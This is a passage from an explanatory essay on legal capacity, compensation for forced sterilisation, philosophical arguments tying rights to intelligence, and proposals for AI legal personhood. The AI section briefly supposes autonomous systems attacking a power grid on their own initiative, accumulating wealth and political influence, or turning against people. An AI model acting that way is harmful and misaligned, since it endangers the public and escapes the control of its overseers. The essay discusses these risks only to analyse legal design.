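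In place of such tests, the committee wants supported decision-making. A disabled person chooses trusted people to explain the options and help communicate the choice, and can refuse or end this support. Outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. If serious efforts to discover those wishes fail, supporters must follow the best interpretation of the person's "will and preferences" instead of their own view of the person's best interests. Countries must also abolish the older system, in which someone else decides, and can't just offer support alongside it. In the example, Alan's adviser could keep explaining the investment, but Alan could buy it if he still wanted it. The committee says that protection against undue influence must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

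### Who protects a person who decides badly?

Critics think this would abandon some of the people it is meant to help. The psychologist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in 2015 that the committee's reading of Article 12 threatened other rights of people with mental disabilities, including the rights to health and life. In BC's case, for example, her psychiatrist said that an overwhelming wish to end her life prevented her from weighing information about her care. If nobody could have overruled her, she might have left the care home before the treatment had time to work.

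Supporters can also take over a person's decisions. The psychiatrist described BC as "extraordinarily passive" and inclined to believe whatever people in authority told her. A dominating supporter could make all her decisions while the law treated them as hers, and she would find them harder to challenge than a court order. The committee's safeguards are meant to prevent this, but somebody would have to judge whether BC was expressing her own will, which is hard to do without assessing her mind.

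Defenders of the committee can reply that officials have long justified taking rights away as protection. North Carolina's eugenics board recommended the "protection of sterilization" for one young mother, and documents from 1972 described the sterilisation of a thirteen-year-old girl in the state as in her best interest. They argue that any test of ability, however carefully lawmakers word it, lets the people who run it repeat the old exclusions. The history supports their distrust of assessors, but it is much less help in deciding what to do when a person can't express any preference, or when her present wish could kill her.

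A UK Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 complicated the dispute. In *Cheshire West* in 2014, the court had adopted a test under which many people who lacked capacity counted as deprived of their liberty in care, even if they seemed content, and so were entitled to independent checks. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reports that the court has unanimously abandoned that test. Someone who lacks legal capacity may have validly consented if they have a basic understanding of their situation and show that they accept it, but judges must not infer consent where there is serious doubt.

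The ruling gives more weight to what disabled people appear to want, as the UN committee recommends. Yet three charities that took part in the case called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. A passive resident may look content, and if officials treat that as consent, she loses the checks that might have revealed a problem.

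Research does little to settle the argument. The legal scholars Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell reviewed the evidence on supported decision-making in 2013 and found almost none on how people with supporters actually reached decisions, or whether those decisions were good. BC's progress is mildly encouraging. Her psychiatrist first predicted that she would take years to gain capacity over her care, but with therapy and gradually increasing independence she improved enough that he suggested reassessing her in six months. However, she received this support in a care home she was not free to leave for good, so her case doesn't show whether support works without compulsion.

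### Paying people whom the state sterilised

New rules on capacity came too late for people whom officials had already sterilised. North Carolina's governor apologised in 2002, but WRAL's *Eugenics compensation law challenged in court* reports that legislators did not create a compensation fund until 2013. The programme had ended almost forty years earlier.

The law, reprinted by the North Carolina Department of Administration as *Eugenics Asexualization and Sterilization Compensation Program*, divided $10 million equally among successful claimants. To qualify, a victim had to have been alive on 30 June 2013 and operated on under the authority of the state's Eugenics Board. The law still sorted people by competence. It treated a child or an "incompetent adult" as an involuntary patient even if a parent or guardian had agreed, but it presumed that a competent adult had given informed consent.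 These claimants had to prove that they had not consented, usually to an operation more than forty years earlier.

North Carolina approved 220 of 786 compensation claims. The approved claimants were about 3% of the roughly 7,600 people sterilised. Many of the others had died, but Charlotte Lozier Institute's *North Carolina Eugenics Victims Still Seeking Justice due to Compensation Technicality* cites an official estimate that 1,500 to 2,000 victims were still alive. Associated Press' *Final compensation check sent* lists payments to each recipient of $20,000 in 2014, $15,000 in 2015 and almost $10,500 in 2018. The total of about $45,500 is far below the 740,780 Canadian dollars that a judge awarded Leilani Muir in Alberta. Elaine Riddick, who was sterilised at fourteen without knowing it, was one of the first to welcome the payments. She told The Daily Tar Heel, in *Forced sterilization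 compensation begins in NC* (2014), that she was proud of the state.

Debra Blackmon was among the victims who received no compensation. She was thirteen in 1972, when officials thought it best for her to be sterilised. WUNC's *Why some NC sterilization victims won't get share of $10 million fund* (2014) reports that two social workers visited her home and told her parents she would have a minor operation to tie her tubes. The surgeon instead removed her uterus. Her niece found the court order, the consent form and hospital papers that called the operation a "eugenics sterilization". But a local judge had approved it, citing a state law, and the Eugenics Board had no record of her. The state rejected her claim. Paul Stam, a legislator who helped pass the compensation law, said that sterilisations outside the board "didn't even come up".

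Blackmon's lawyer thought there could be dozens or hundreds of similar cases. Carolina Journal's *Eugenics compensation debate continues* quotes another woman, sterilised in 1974, who testified that a county social worker had threatened to take away her two daughters if she refused. A claimant without a board petition argued for a generous reading of the law in *In re House* (2016), but the North Carolina Court of Appeals held that the law's wording was clear. The court later rejected a claim by the estates of three victims who had died before the cutoff date.

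The fund was a fixed sum, so excluding people saved the state nothing, and each additional recipient would have reduced the other victims' shares. If all 1,500 to 2,000 survivors had qualified, each would have received between $5,000 and $6,700. The law also delayed the final payment until every appeal had ended, so elderly victims had to wait while the courts decided the appeals of people it excluded.

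In 2015, Virginia became the second state to compensate victims of forced sterilization, offering $25,000 to each survivor. The offer came more than four decades after the state's last operations under the 1924 Act and over thirty years after Carrie Buck's death.

Japan began paying victims sooner after its law ended than North Carolina did, and its scheme is now broader. Under a law in force from 1948 to 1996, doctors sterilised about 25,000 people because of disability or supposedly hereditary illness, some 16,500 without their consent. In 2019 parliament offered survivors 3.2 million yen each. The government fought lawsuits seeking more, citing a rule that ended claims after twenty years. In July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court held that the sterilisation law had been unconstitutional and that applying the time limit to its victims would be grossly unjust. That October, parliament raised the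 payment to 15 million yen, then about $100,000, and added 5 million for spouses. Unlike North Carolina, Japan lets the families of dead victims claim compensation.

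## Can rights depend on intelligence without endangering everyone's rights?

Under English capacity law, a man who cannot weigh up an investment may lose control of it, but nobody doubts that he is a person. In 1972 Joseph Fletcher, an American theologian who wrote about medical ethics, proposed using IQ scores to decide who counts as a person. He listed fifteen marks of being human, including self-awareness, curiosity and concern for others, and thought they all required a minimum level of intelligence. He considered anyone who scored below 40 on the Stanford-Binet test "questionably a person", and anyone who scored below 20 not a person.

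Fletcher wanted the list to guide decisions about abortion, euthanasia and medical care in general. Macklin (1983), in *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, quotes a later version from 1979, in which Fletcher wrote: "Idiots, that is to say, are not human." Specialists had stopped using the word by then. Terman had used it in 1916 for people with IQs below 20 or 25, so Fletcher's lower cutoff almost matched the upper limit of that old category.

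Fletcher did not say clearly what others could do to people below the line. Macklin infers that they would have, at best, the protection given to animals, and that they might be sacrificed to benefit people above the line. Fletcher judged actions by their consequences and saw no need for the language of rights. Macklin observes that when such a theory requires sacrificing some human beings for the good of the rest, calling them non-persons makes the result easier to accept.

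### Hauerwas on the test and its purpose

Another theologian, Stanley Hauerwas, replied within a year in *The Retarded and the Criteria for the Human* (1973). He first argued that a line at an IQ of 20 or 40 was close to arbitrary, because psychologists disagreed about what intelligence involves and how the Stanford-Binet test relates to it.

The statistics support him. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, the normal curve puts about one person in 30,000 below 40 and one in 20 million below 20. Many more people than that have disabilities this severe, usually because of a genetic condition or brain damage, but a test publisher's sample of a few thousand will contain hardly any of them. That leaves almost no one to compare such a person with, so the difference between scores of 19 and 21 means very little.

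Fletcher's other marks were too vague for a doctor to apply, and he hadn't explained which were necessary and which sufficient. If a proper balance of reason and feeling were necessary, Hauerwas wrote, some of us would be "in perpetual peril" of losing our status as humans.

Hauerwas objected mainly to having such criteria at all, so a better test would not have satisfied him. He asked what anyone was supposed to do with the result. Should society stop trying to improve schools and homes for people with severe disabilities, or stop caring for old people who no longer qualified? Even if a criterion showed that a life was not "fully human", somebody would still have to decide whether to care for the person living it. He thought people should ask what it takes to be human only about themselves, to examine their own conduct. He added that the label "retarded" had less to do with a person's weaknesses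 than with "the complexity of the demands of our society".

He conceded that doctors need some rules of thumb, because new technology can keep patients alive in conditions that used to kill them. This concedes more than it seems to, because a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a baby with very little brain function has to consider what the child's mind will be like. But the surgeon can ask whether the operation will help the child without first asking whether the child is a person.

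An obvious alternative to Fletcher's rule is to count everyone born to human parents as a person. Lusthaus (1985) quotes the legal scholar John Robertson's view that human parentage is "a necessary and sufficient condition for personhood". This would protect everybody Fletcher left out, though it doesn't explain why parentage matters so much. Macklin doubts that arguments can settle the choice of definition, because writers tend to pick the one that fits the moral conclusions they already hold. Baruch Brody, one of the philosophers she discusses, found that alarming. He argued that if people simply decide who counts as a person, a prejudiced majority can choose a standard that a minority fails.

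### Wikler's argument

Daniel Wikler, an American philosopher, described a danger that does not require any prejudice. He raised it in 1979, when he was writing about adults with mild intellectual disability. He returned to it in a later chapter on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other technology to raise mental ability. The chapter's subtitle, which Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, give in full, asks "Do Civil Liberties Presuppose Roughly Equal Mental Ability?" The argument runs roughly as follows:

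1. Society may restrict adults who cannot manage its ordinary demands, in order to protect them. It may take over their finances, for example, or limit where they can go.
2. How hard those demands are depends on how people have arranged society, and the more able do most of the arranging.
3. Enhancement could produce a large group of people who are as far above today's normal ability as normal people are above adults whom courts now judge incompetent.
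4. This group could arrange society to suit itself, and people of normal ability today would then be unable to manage.
5. The enhanced could therefore restrict them, for the reason given in the first premise.

Suppose Maria, a woman of average intelligence, has always run her own affairs. After cognitive enhancement becomes common, the standard lease grows to 400 pages of conditions, which her enhanced neighbours can read in a minute. Maria signs a lease that lets the landlord claim her savings. A court finds that she cannot safely make contracts and appoints a guardian, even though her mind works as well as it did before.

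Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, report that Wikler tentatively answered yes. He thought the enhanced might even have a duty, in some circumstances, to treat everyone else paternalistically. Maria's guardian may be kind and make better decisions than she would. Readers who still find her treatment outrageous have a reason to reexamine the first premise, which most people accept without much thought when it applies to someone else.

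In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas extends the argument to politics. He points out that most people see nothing wrong with democratic institutions that some disabled adults cannot understand and that exclude children by law. Greatly enhanced beings might claim the same right to replace those institutions with ones too complicated for ordinary people to understand. He counts this as an unusual kind of harm, because it would make it permissible to treat people in ways that would previously have wronged them.

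Douglas does not think such harms obviously outweigh the benefits of enhancement, which could include lower prices and faster scientific progress for everyone. Jefferson and colleagues argue that some enhancements could make people better citizens, though they also consider the risk of an elite using its political skill to serve itself. Cheaper goods would be poor compensation for Maria. People under guardianship today also benefit from other people's inventions, but many still want to make their own decisions.

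### Where does the threshold lie?

The usual reply to Wikler is the threshold view, on which everyone above some level of ability has equal rights, however far above it they are. Philosophers usually describe this using John Rawls's idea of a range property. His example was being inside a circle, since points near the edge are just as much inside it as points at the centre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that many philosophers think of human equality in the same way.

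Wikler contrasted the threshold view with a relativistic one, in which a person's rights depend on how she compares with other people. Existing law mostly follows the threshold view. For example, a professor of finance can't take charge of a plumber's pension, even if she would invest it much better.

An IQ cutoff is a bad way to apply the threshold view, because an IQ score compares a person with other people. If enhancement raised average performance by 30 points on today's scale and left the spread unchanged, Maria's score would fall from 100 to 70 when the test was next renormed, even if she performed as well as before.

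An absolute measure of ability would fix that, but someone would still have to decide how much ability is enough. If the standard is managing society's ordinary demands, it rises whenever enhanced people make those demands harder, and Maria loses her rights anyway. English capacity law doesn't fully avoid this problem, because each decision in a more complicated world requires understanding and weighing more information.

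It is also hard to explain why the threshold should matter so much. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 30. Someone at 31 has the same rights as someone at 95, although she is far closer in ability to someone at 29 who has lost them. A threshold can be justified for some rights, such as voting. Once a voter understands what an election is and can express a choice, further understanding doesn't give her a greater stake in the result. It is much harder to explain why a small difference in reasoning should decide whether a being has the whole set of human rights.

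Taking away fewer rights at a time can reduce the harm. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and recommends limited guardianship. Maria might then need help with leases but keep control of everything else. She would still lose some of her rights, but fewer than under full guardianship.

A mixed standard gives her less protection. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares paternalism with political rule by the wise, accepts that knowing better does not by itself justify taking charge. But it finds it plausible that taking charge is justified if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. An enhanced guardian would easily meet the second condition, which is comparative, so her protection would depend on what "low enough" means.

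A classical liberal, who thinks the state exists mainly to protect individual liberty, could object to a much earlier step in the argument. On this view, a right to liberty limits what other people may do to Maria, and she doesn't have to earn it by managing well. The state can punish fraud and refuse to enforce a lease that she could not have understood, but it can't take over her affairs just because somebody else would run them better. The enhanced may use 400-page leases among themselves as long as they don't force her to sign one.

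This reply works well for private contracts, because different people can use different contracts, but it is weaker for taxes, courts and elections, which everyone in a country has to share. Liberals have also generally made exceptions. Mill, for example, set a threshold in *On Liberty* by limiting his defence of freedom to people "in the maturity of their faculties".

The weakest step in Wikler's argument is probably the assumption that able people may make society as demanding as they like and then restrict the rights of anyone who can't keep up. If they design a lease that a quarter of the population can't read, they have caused much of the incapacity, and they owe those people a simpler lease or help with the long one. Anyone who makes this argument on Maria's behalf has to accept that it already applies to adults with mild intellectual disability, who can fairly ask why the forms, contracts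 and benefit rules they can't manage need to be so complicated.

### Animals and the most severely disabled people

Wikler's argument concerns who may run whose life. It doesn't settle how much each person matters, which philosophers discuss as a question of moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Philosophers usually say that ordinary adults have full moral status, but they have found it difficult to explain why humans have it and other animals don't.

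Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan are the philosophers best known for raising this problem, using an argument from species overlap. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) starts from a belief he thinks most people hold, that it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Asked to justify this, people usually mention human abilities, such as self-consciousness or acting for reasons. But some human beings have never had these abilities to a greater degree than a chimpanzee does, and never will. Nobody suggests killing them for their organs, even to save several people. So either these abilities do not explain the difference in status, or it is wrong to believe that killing the chimpanzee is permissible or that killing these human beings is not.

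Someone who bases rights on intelligence might still defend the rights of babies by appealing to their potential, and the rights of people with dementia by appealing to their past abilities. Neither appeal covers someone born with a permanent and very severe intellectual disability.

The argument covers far fewer people than most of the laws in this history did. McMahan says in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* that none of his claims applies to people with mild or moderate impairments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers today would deny that such people have full moral status. The argument would not have counted against Carrie Buck or Leilani Muir, even if their low scores had been accurate.

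The philosophers who first used this argument wanted to change how people treat animals. McMahan writes that he took up the subject mainly because liberal views on abortion seemed hard to reconcile with common beliefs about severely disabled people. He thinks traditional beliefs about animals should change more than beliefs about disabled people. He admits that raising the question could nonetheless lead to worse treatment of people who have often been neglected and abused. Even a slightly lower status could have terrible consequences if, for instance, it allowed researchers to use disabled people in experiments now performed on primates.

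The simplest way to block the argument is to say that belonging to the human species is enough to have rights. McMahan replies that most people don't consistently believe this, because they accept some abortions and some research on embryos, and fetuses and embryos are human too. His reply doesn't work against someone who opposes both. Others defend the species rule as a form of loyalty, like the special duties people owe their families. But loyalty gives only other humans a reason to respect a disabled person, and intelligent beings of another species could use the same principle to favour their own species.

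A few philosophers appeal to the abilities a person could have had. Shelly Kagan suggests that severely disabled people matter as much as others because they could have had ordinary abilities without illness or injury. David DeGrazia asks why this bad luck should give anyone a higher status, since status can hardly be a consolation for narrowly missing out on those abilities.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher of disability and care, objects to basing moral status on cognitive ability. She proposes basing it on the capacity to give and receive love, which would include many people whom a test of reasoning excludes. But this is still a threshold, and it would exclude some humans and probably include some animals.

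She also sees no reason to assume that any human being has as little ability as the argument supposes. Examiners can easily underestimate how much a person who doesn't speak understands. McMahan answers that the brain develops gradually before and after birth, and that development can stop at any stage, so such people very likely exist. He is probably right. But a doctor can't infer from this that a particular patient is one of them, and a mistake could be fatal.

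Kittay's deepest disagreement with McMahan is about method. She holds that no argument should persuade us to give up the conviction that it is terribly wrong to perform painful experiments on people who can't consent and won't benefit. McMahan thinks even firm convictions need scrutiny when they conflict with equally firm ones. His position is hard to reject as a general rule, because Holmes and his colleagues were also sure they were right. Still, when a theory of moral status conflicts with a disabled person's claim to protection, philosophers have good grounds for doubting the theory first. Such theories are new and disputed, and the people harmed by an error could not argue back.

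### Could some beings matter more than humans?

McMahan also asks whether there might be a second threshold above ordinary human beings. He imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals. He assumes for the sake of argument that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it would save about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. He finds it not implausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing one ordinary person. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

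Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, rejects this. In a passage that McMahan quotes, he argues that increasing the abilities that make someone a person would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and hardly anyone concludes that better reasoners have higher moral status. This argument has the same form as Rawls's circle, and it implies that a supra-person would only be further inside the circle.

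McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about beings who merely have more of the abilities we already have. But he points out that new abilities can emerge when old ones improve, as self-consciousness presumably did in our ancestors. Supra-persons might, for example, have a strong form of free will, which many people believe sets humans apart from animals but many philosophers think humans lack. They might also be able to experience another being's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan concedes that his speculations "prove nothing", but he finds it "too congenial to be true" that there should be exactly one threshold, with every human being above it and every animal below.

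His numbers are weaker evidence than they first appear, because he also assumes that supra-persons live longer and can enjoy greater well-being, so each would lose more by dying. Someone who thinks all persons have equal status could still accept that it is worse, other things equal, to let a larger loss happen. To test whether status itself makes a difference, one would have to imagine a supra-person with no more to lose than an ordinary human, and it is much less tempting to say that her life should count for more.

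Greater ability might not even raise a being's status. *Weak transhumanism* cites a 2020 argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower it.

The species rule that protects disabled humans has an uncomfortable result when applied to supra-persons. A supra-person with a severe brain injury might have only the abilities of an average human adult. If her species has a higher status than ours, the rule ranks her above a human with the same abilities, whereas a rule based on individual abilities would rank them equally. Most people would find the species rule's result absurd. They could avoid it by denying that any species ranks above humans, but they would then have to explain why humans rank above chimpanzees.

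### Interests, competence and worth

Much of the confusion in these debates comes from using intelligence as evidence of several different things. One is a being's interests, meaning what is good or bad for it. A woman with plans for next year loses them if she dies, while a mouse presumably has no such plans. McMahan argues that people with very limited abilities cannot have some of the best things in life, such as deep friendships or major achievements. His claim about friendship is doubtful, because it is hard to know what a person who can't speak feels.

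Intelligence is poor evidence about many other interests. A man who would score 20 on an IQ test can be in as much pain as one who would score 120. He may be more frightened in hospital, because nobody can explain to him that the treatment will soon be over. His low score is no reason for doctors to give him less pain relief, and it may be a reason to take more care.

Intelligence can also affect whether someone is competent to exercise a right. A person needs some understanding to choose between candidates or agree to a loan, but not to benefit from a right not to be beaten, starved or used in a dangerous experiment. So a finding of incompetence should affect only the rights that depend on the missing ability, and it doesn't make the person's interests any less important. If Carrie Buck had been unable to manage money, Virginia would have had a reason to help her manage it, but no reason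 to sterilize her.

Fletcher used intelligence to measure people's worth, and treated those below his line as if they mattered less or not at all. Neither of the other uses implies that people differ in worth. Someone may have simple wishes and be unable to sign a contract, but those wishes can still matter as much as anyone else's. Holmes moved between these ideas in *Buck v. Bell* when he went from a finding that a woman was feeble-minded to describing people like her as a drain on the strength of the state.

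The philosopher Benjamin Sachs would drop the idea of moral status and ask directly which attributes justify which rights. This would prevent much confusion, because a low score could no longer cancel every right at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that thresholds would still need to be justified. Sachs's approach would at least divide one large question into smaller ones, some of which have reasonable answers.

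A right can therefore depend on ability without much danger to everyone else if using the right requires that ability and the required level does not rise as others become more able. A driving test roughly meets these conditions. New drivers don't fail because racing drivers exist, although they might if roads were designed by and for much better drivers. Making worth depend on intelligence is far more dangerous, because a person of any ability could lose standing when someone more intelligent came along. That danger is a strong reason to keep such a principle out of the law, but it doesn't prove the principle false. Someone who believed it could reply that moral truths may be unwelcome, but they would still need an argument that intelligence makes a being matter more, and neither Fletcher's list nor McMahan's thought experiments provide one.

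## Which proposals tie an AI system's legal status to what it can do?

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that "the most sophisticated autonomous robots" might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter condemning the idea, and the Parliament has not returned to it. AI systems still have no rights or duties of their own under American law, but scholars have proposed several ways to give them some, many of which depend on what a system can do.

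Legal personhood doesn't imply moral status. Corporations are legal persons because that is useful to people, and they don't have to pass an intelligence test. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes this instrumental reason from an inherent one, that a being deserves recognition for its own sake. He thinks most legal systems could grant AI systems personhood, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* also contrasts "thin" personhood, which lets a company own property, make contracts and sue, with "thick" personhood, which adds political rights such as the vote.

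The main proposals based on ability compare as follows:

| Proposal | What triggers status | What the system gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale | Autonomy, intentionality (acting on purpose) or awareness | More rights and duties as these increase | Courts |
| Inverted scale | The same qualities | Fewer rights and duties as these increase | Courts |
| Right-by-right test | Ability to use a right and keep its duties, and exposure to punishment | That right, with its duties | A court |
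| Property and contract rights | Being an advanced agent with its own goals | Property, contracts and liability | Most likely a legislature |
| Precautionary personhood | Signs of acting without human direction | A company to act through, under a human-controlled parent | At first, the company's founders, under existing law |

### Sliding scales

A company's separate personhood often protects the people behind it from lawsuits. Under the ordinary sliding scale, an AI system would protect its developer in the same way, and the protection would grow with the system's autonomy. An online essay, *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, gives the example of an attack on a power grid. If a chatbot tells a user how to bring down the grid and the user does it, the developer may have to pay. If a highly autonomous system attacks the grid by itself, the system is liable instead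 of the developer. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to release the more dangerous system.

Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, would instead give a system fewer rights and duties the more autonomous, aware or intentional it is. Its developer would stay liable for the attack on the grid, and so would have good reason to test the system before release. The essay praises this but raises two objections: it is unclear who would pay if the developer had gone bankrupt or was itself an AI system, and a system able to suffer could never gain legal protection.

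Banteka's version is safer for the public, but developers would still be tempted to make their systems look less autonomous than they are, much as Binet expected some parents to coach a child to fail.

### One right at a time

*Legal Personhood*, another online essay, proposes judging each right separately, roughly as English law judges capacity for each decision. Suppose an AI system claims freedom of speech. A court would ask:

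1. Can the system understand this right and choose to use it?
2. Can it understand the duties that come with the right, such as not libelling people, and keep them?
3. If it broke those duties, could the authorities impose the appropriate consequences?

The system would have to prove its abilities, which reverses the English presumption of capacity. The third question depends on whether the police could be sure of catching the system, not on its abilities. A system confined to one server might pass, then lose the right after an upgrade that let it copy itself across many computers.

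The essay relies on New York cases in which courts refused to treat chimpanzees as legal persons, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. But young children can't bear them either, and as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor note in *AI as Legal Persons*, children and incapacitated adults are normally persons in law, with guardians to act for them. Requiring the ability to bear duties therefore makes sense for powers that can hurt other people, such as running a bank account, but much less for protections such as a rule against cruelty.

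### Property and contracts for capable agents

The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that if an AI agent causes harm on its own initiative, a victim may be unable to prove that any human was at fault. It also argues that an agent with its own goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these gives it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it can feel fear.

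Ability matters in this argument because a fine can't deter a system that has no lasting goals. The argument doesn't depend on cleverer systems deserving more rights. But AI Frontiers concedes that corporate fines work through people who fear prison or angry shareholders, and that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour. A powerful system might also use property rights to accumulate wealth and political influence at people's expense. And a victim gains nothing by suing a system unless it has assets that courts can seize.

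Two governments have plans that might provide some evidence. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial. In October, James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). It was still only a proposal in mid-November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

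Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill for AI-operated companies in May (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026). The bill attaches legal status to a type of company. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) said it would make the country a laboratory of artificial impunity. That may be too harsh, because the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, 2026).

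### Personhood as a precaution

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, also uses company law, but starts from uncertainty about what AI systems are. He lists eleven signs that a system works independently enough that treating it as a mere object causes problems. The signs include setting its own sub-goals, planning over long periods, correcting its own errors and remembering earlier sessions. Such a system would run an operating company. A human would control the parent company and keep a veto, formal liability and the power to shut the system down. Brensing is preparing a trial with companies in the European Union.

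He argues that treating a morally important system as an object is the worse mistake, because it could cause large-scale suffering and because a capable system with no place in the legal order might turn against people. Wrongly treating a system as morally important wastes money and creates rights that are awkward to withdraw.

The remedy doesn't fit the first of those dangers very well, because a system that could suffer would need protection from suffering, which permission to run a company doesn't provide. AI agents already use tools, plan long tasks and fix their own mistakes, so Brensing's signs also exclude less than one might expect. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whose work he discusses, also think personhood can be a flexible set of obligations. But they want it to preserve human control, while he hopes for cooperation between humans and machines.

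### Proposals based on sentience

Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is a different kind of criterion. A mouse or a person with a very severe intellectual disability can meet it, while a strong chess program may not. Writers usually use it to argue for protection from mistreatment, though some would add fundamental rights.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) applies a theory by the legal scholar Jessica Berg. Under this theory, living humans who have been born are natural persons, and anything else may qualify for limited personhood if it is sentient or if recognising it benefits people. Kalantry thinks current AI systems meet neither condition. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) has a stricter requirement for human-like rights: a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes real pleasure and pain. Hoel and Aguirre doubt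 that the swarms of copies in today's leading systems could have one.

Some proposals use the word "sentience" for something closer to intelligence. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest, a former federal judge, defines AI sentience as a combination of solving unfamiliar problems and being aware of oneself and one's place in the world. Most of this definition can be met without feeling anything, so it could exclude an animal in agony while largely fitting a system that feels nothing. Forrest asks whether systems that are sentient in this sense might have rights to free speech or against unreasonable searches.

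### Why the signs can mislead

A large language model learns by predicting the next words in human writing. People often write about being hurt, frightened or ashamed, so a model that predicts their writing well produces similar sentences, whether or not it feels anything. A reader commenting on the essay about Banteka applies this to rights, arguing that a model trained on human behaviour will nearly always say it wants human rights if asked, because most people would.

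Suppose Priya thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can suffer. She believes there is a 99% chance that a suffering model would say it is suffering, and a 95% chance that a model without feelings would say the same. When the model tells her it is suffering, she should raise her estimate only to about 10.4%. A baby's cry is much better evidence, because the baby hasn't learned to cry by reading about pain. The model's denials would be poor evidence too, since developers can train it to deny having feelings.

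This problem is less serious for abilities. If a system produces a correct proof, it has proved the theorem, however it learned to do so. Qualities such as understanding a duty fall in between, because a system might explain libel law perfectly and still libel someone. The definition also matters. Novelli and colleagues point out that if rationality means elementary planning, and sentience means reacting suitably to unwanted inputs, some AI systems already have both.

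Lists of consciousness indicators are meant to assess an AI system without relying on what it says. Researchers work out what kind of processing each scientific theory of consciousness requires, then look for it in the system's design. Global workspace theory, for example, requires a central store of limited capacity that shares its contents with many specialised parts. A system with more indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness. A system can't change the result through words alone, but the result is only as reliable as the theories, which disagree with one another and come from research on brains.

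No current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. The article also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

### Status without a test of inner qualities

David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, thinks it is a mistake to look for inner qualities that would justify moral standing. Philosophers can't agree on what consciousness is, and nobody can observe it directly in someone else. On his relational account, moral standing comes from how people encounter and respond to others in social life, and they look for qualities to justify it afterwards. Gellers, in *Rights for Robots*, draws on animal and environmental law to work out which kinds of personhood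 a nonhuman might qualify for. Environmental law already gives legal status to things without intelligence. In 2024, for example, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to a river.

Relational accounts avoid ranking anyone by ability, but they give less protection to people without strong relationships. The children at Alberta's training school were probably singled out because they had lost their families' support. Companies that sell AI companions designed to seem human could also manufacture the relationships on which status would depend. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) reject the whole discussion in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*. They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, and they want limits on machines instead.

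### Laws that rule out status in advance

Exclusion bills declare that AI systems cannot be legal persons, whatever their abilities. By September 2026, legislators had introduced them in twelve American states, and four had enacted them: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Tennessee's bill passed by 93 votes to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. That September, a Kentucky Democrat announced an exclusion bill that would also stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). In November, Hoel and Aguirre still counted "at least four" states with bans.

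The early bills were mostly about subjects other than AI. Idaho's also covered animals, inanimate objects and the environment, at a time when public discussion centred on environmentalism and animal rights. Newer bills focus on AI, such as Ohio's House Bill 469, which would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or managing companies, and would make their owners, users or developers responsible for harm the systems cause.

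Sponsors have given religious and practical reasons. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, cites the belief that only humans are made in God's image, and says a donkey able to speak would still be a donkey. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told Kalantry she wanted to protect human rights and individual accountability. Tennessee's sponsors mentioned robot chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software.

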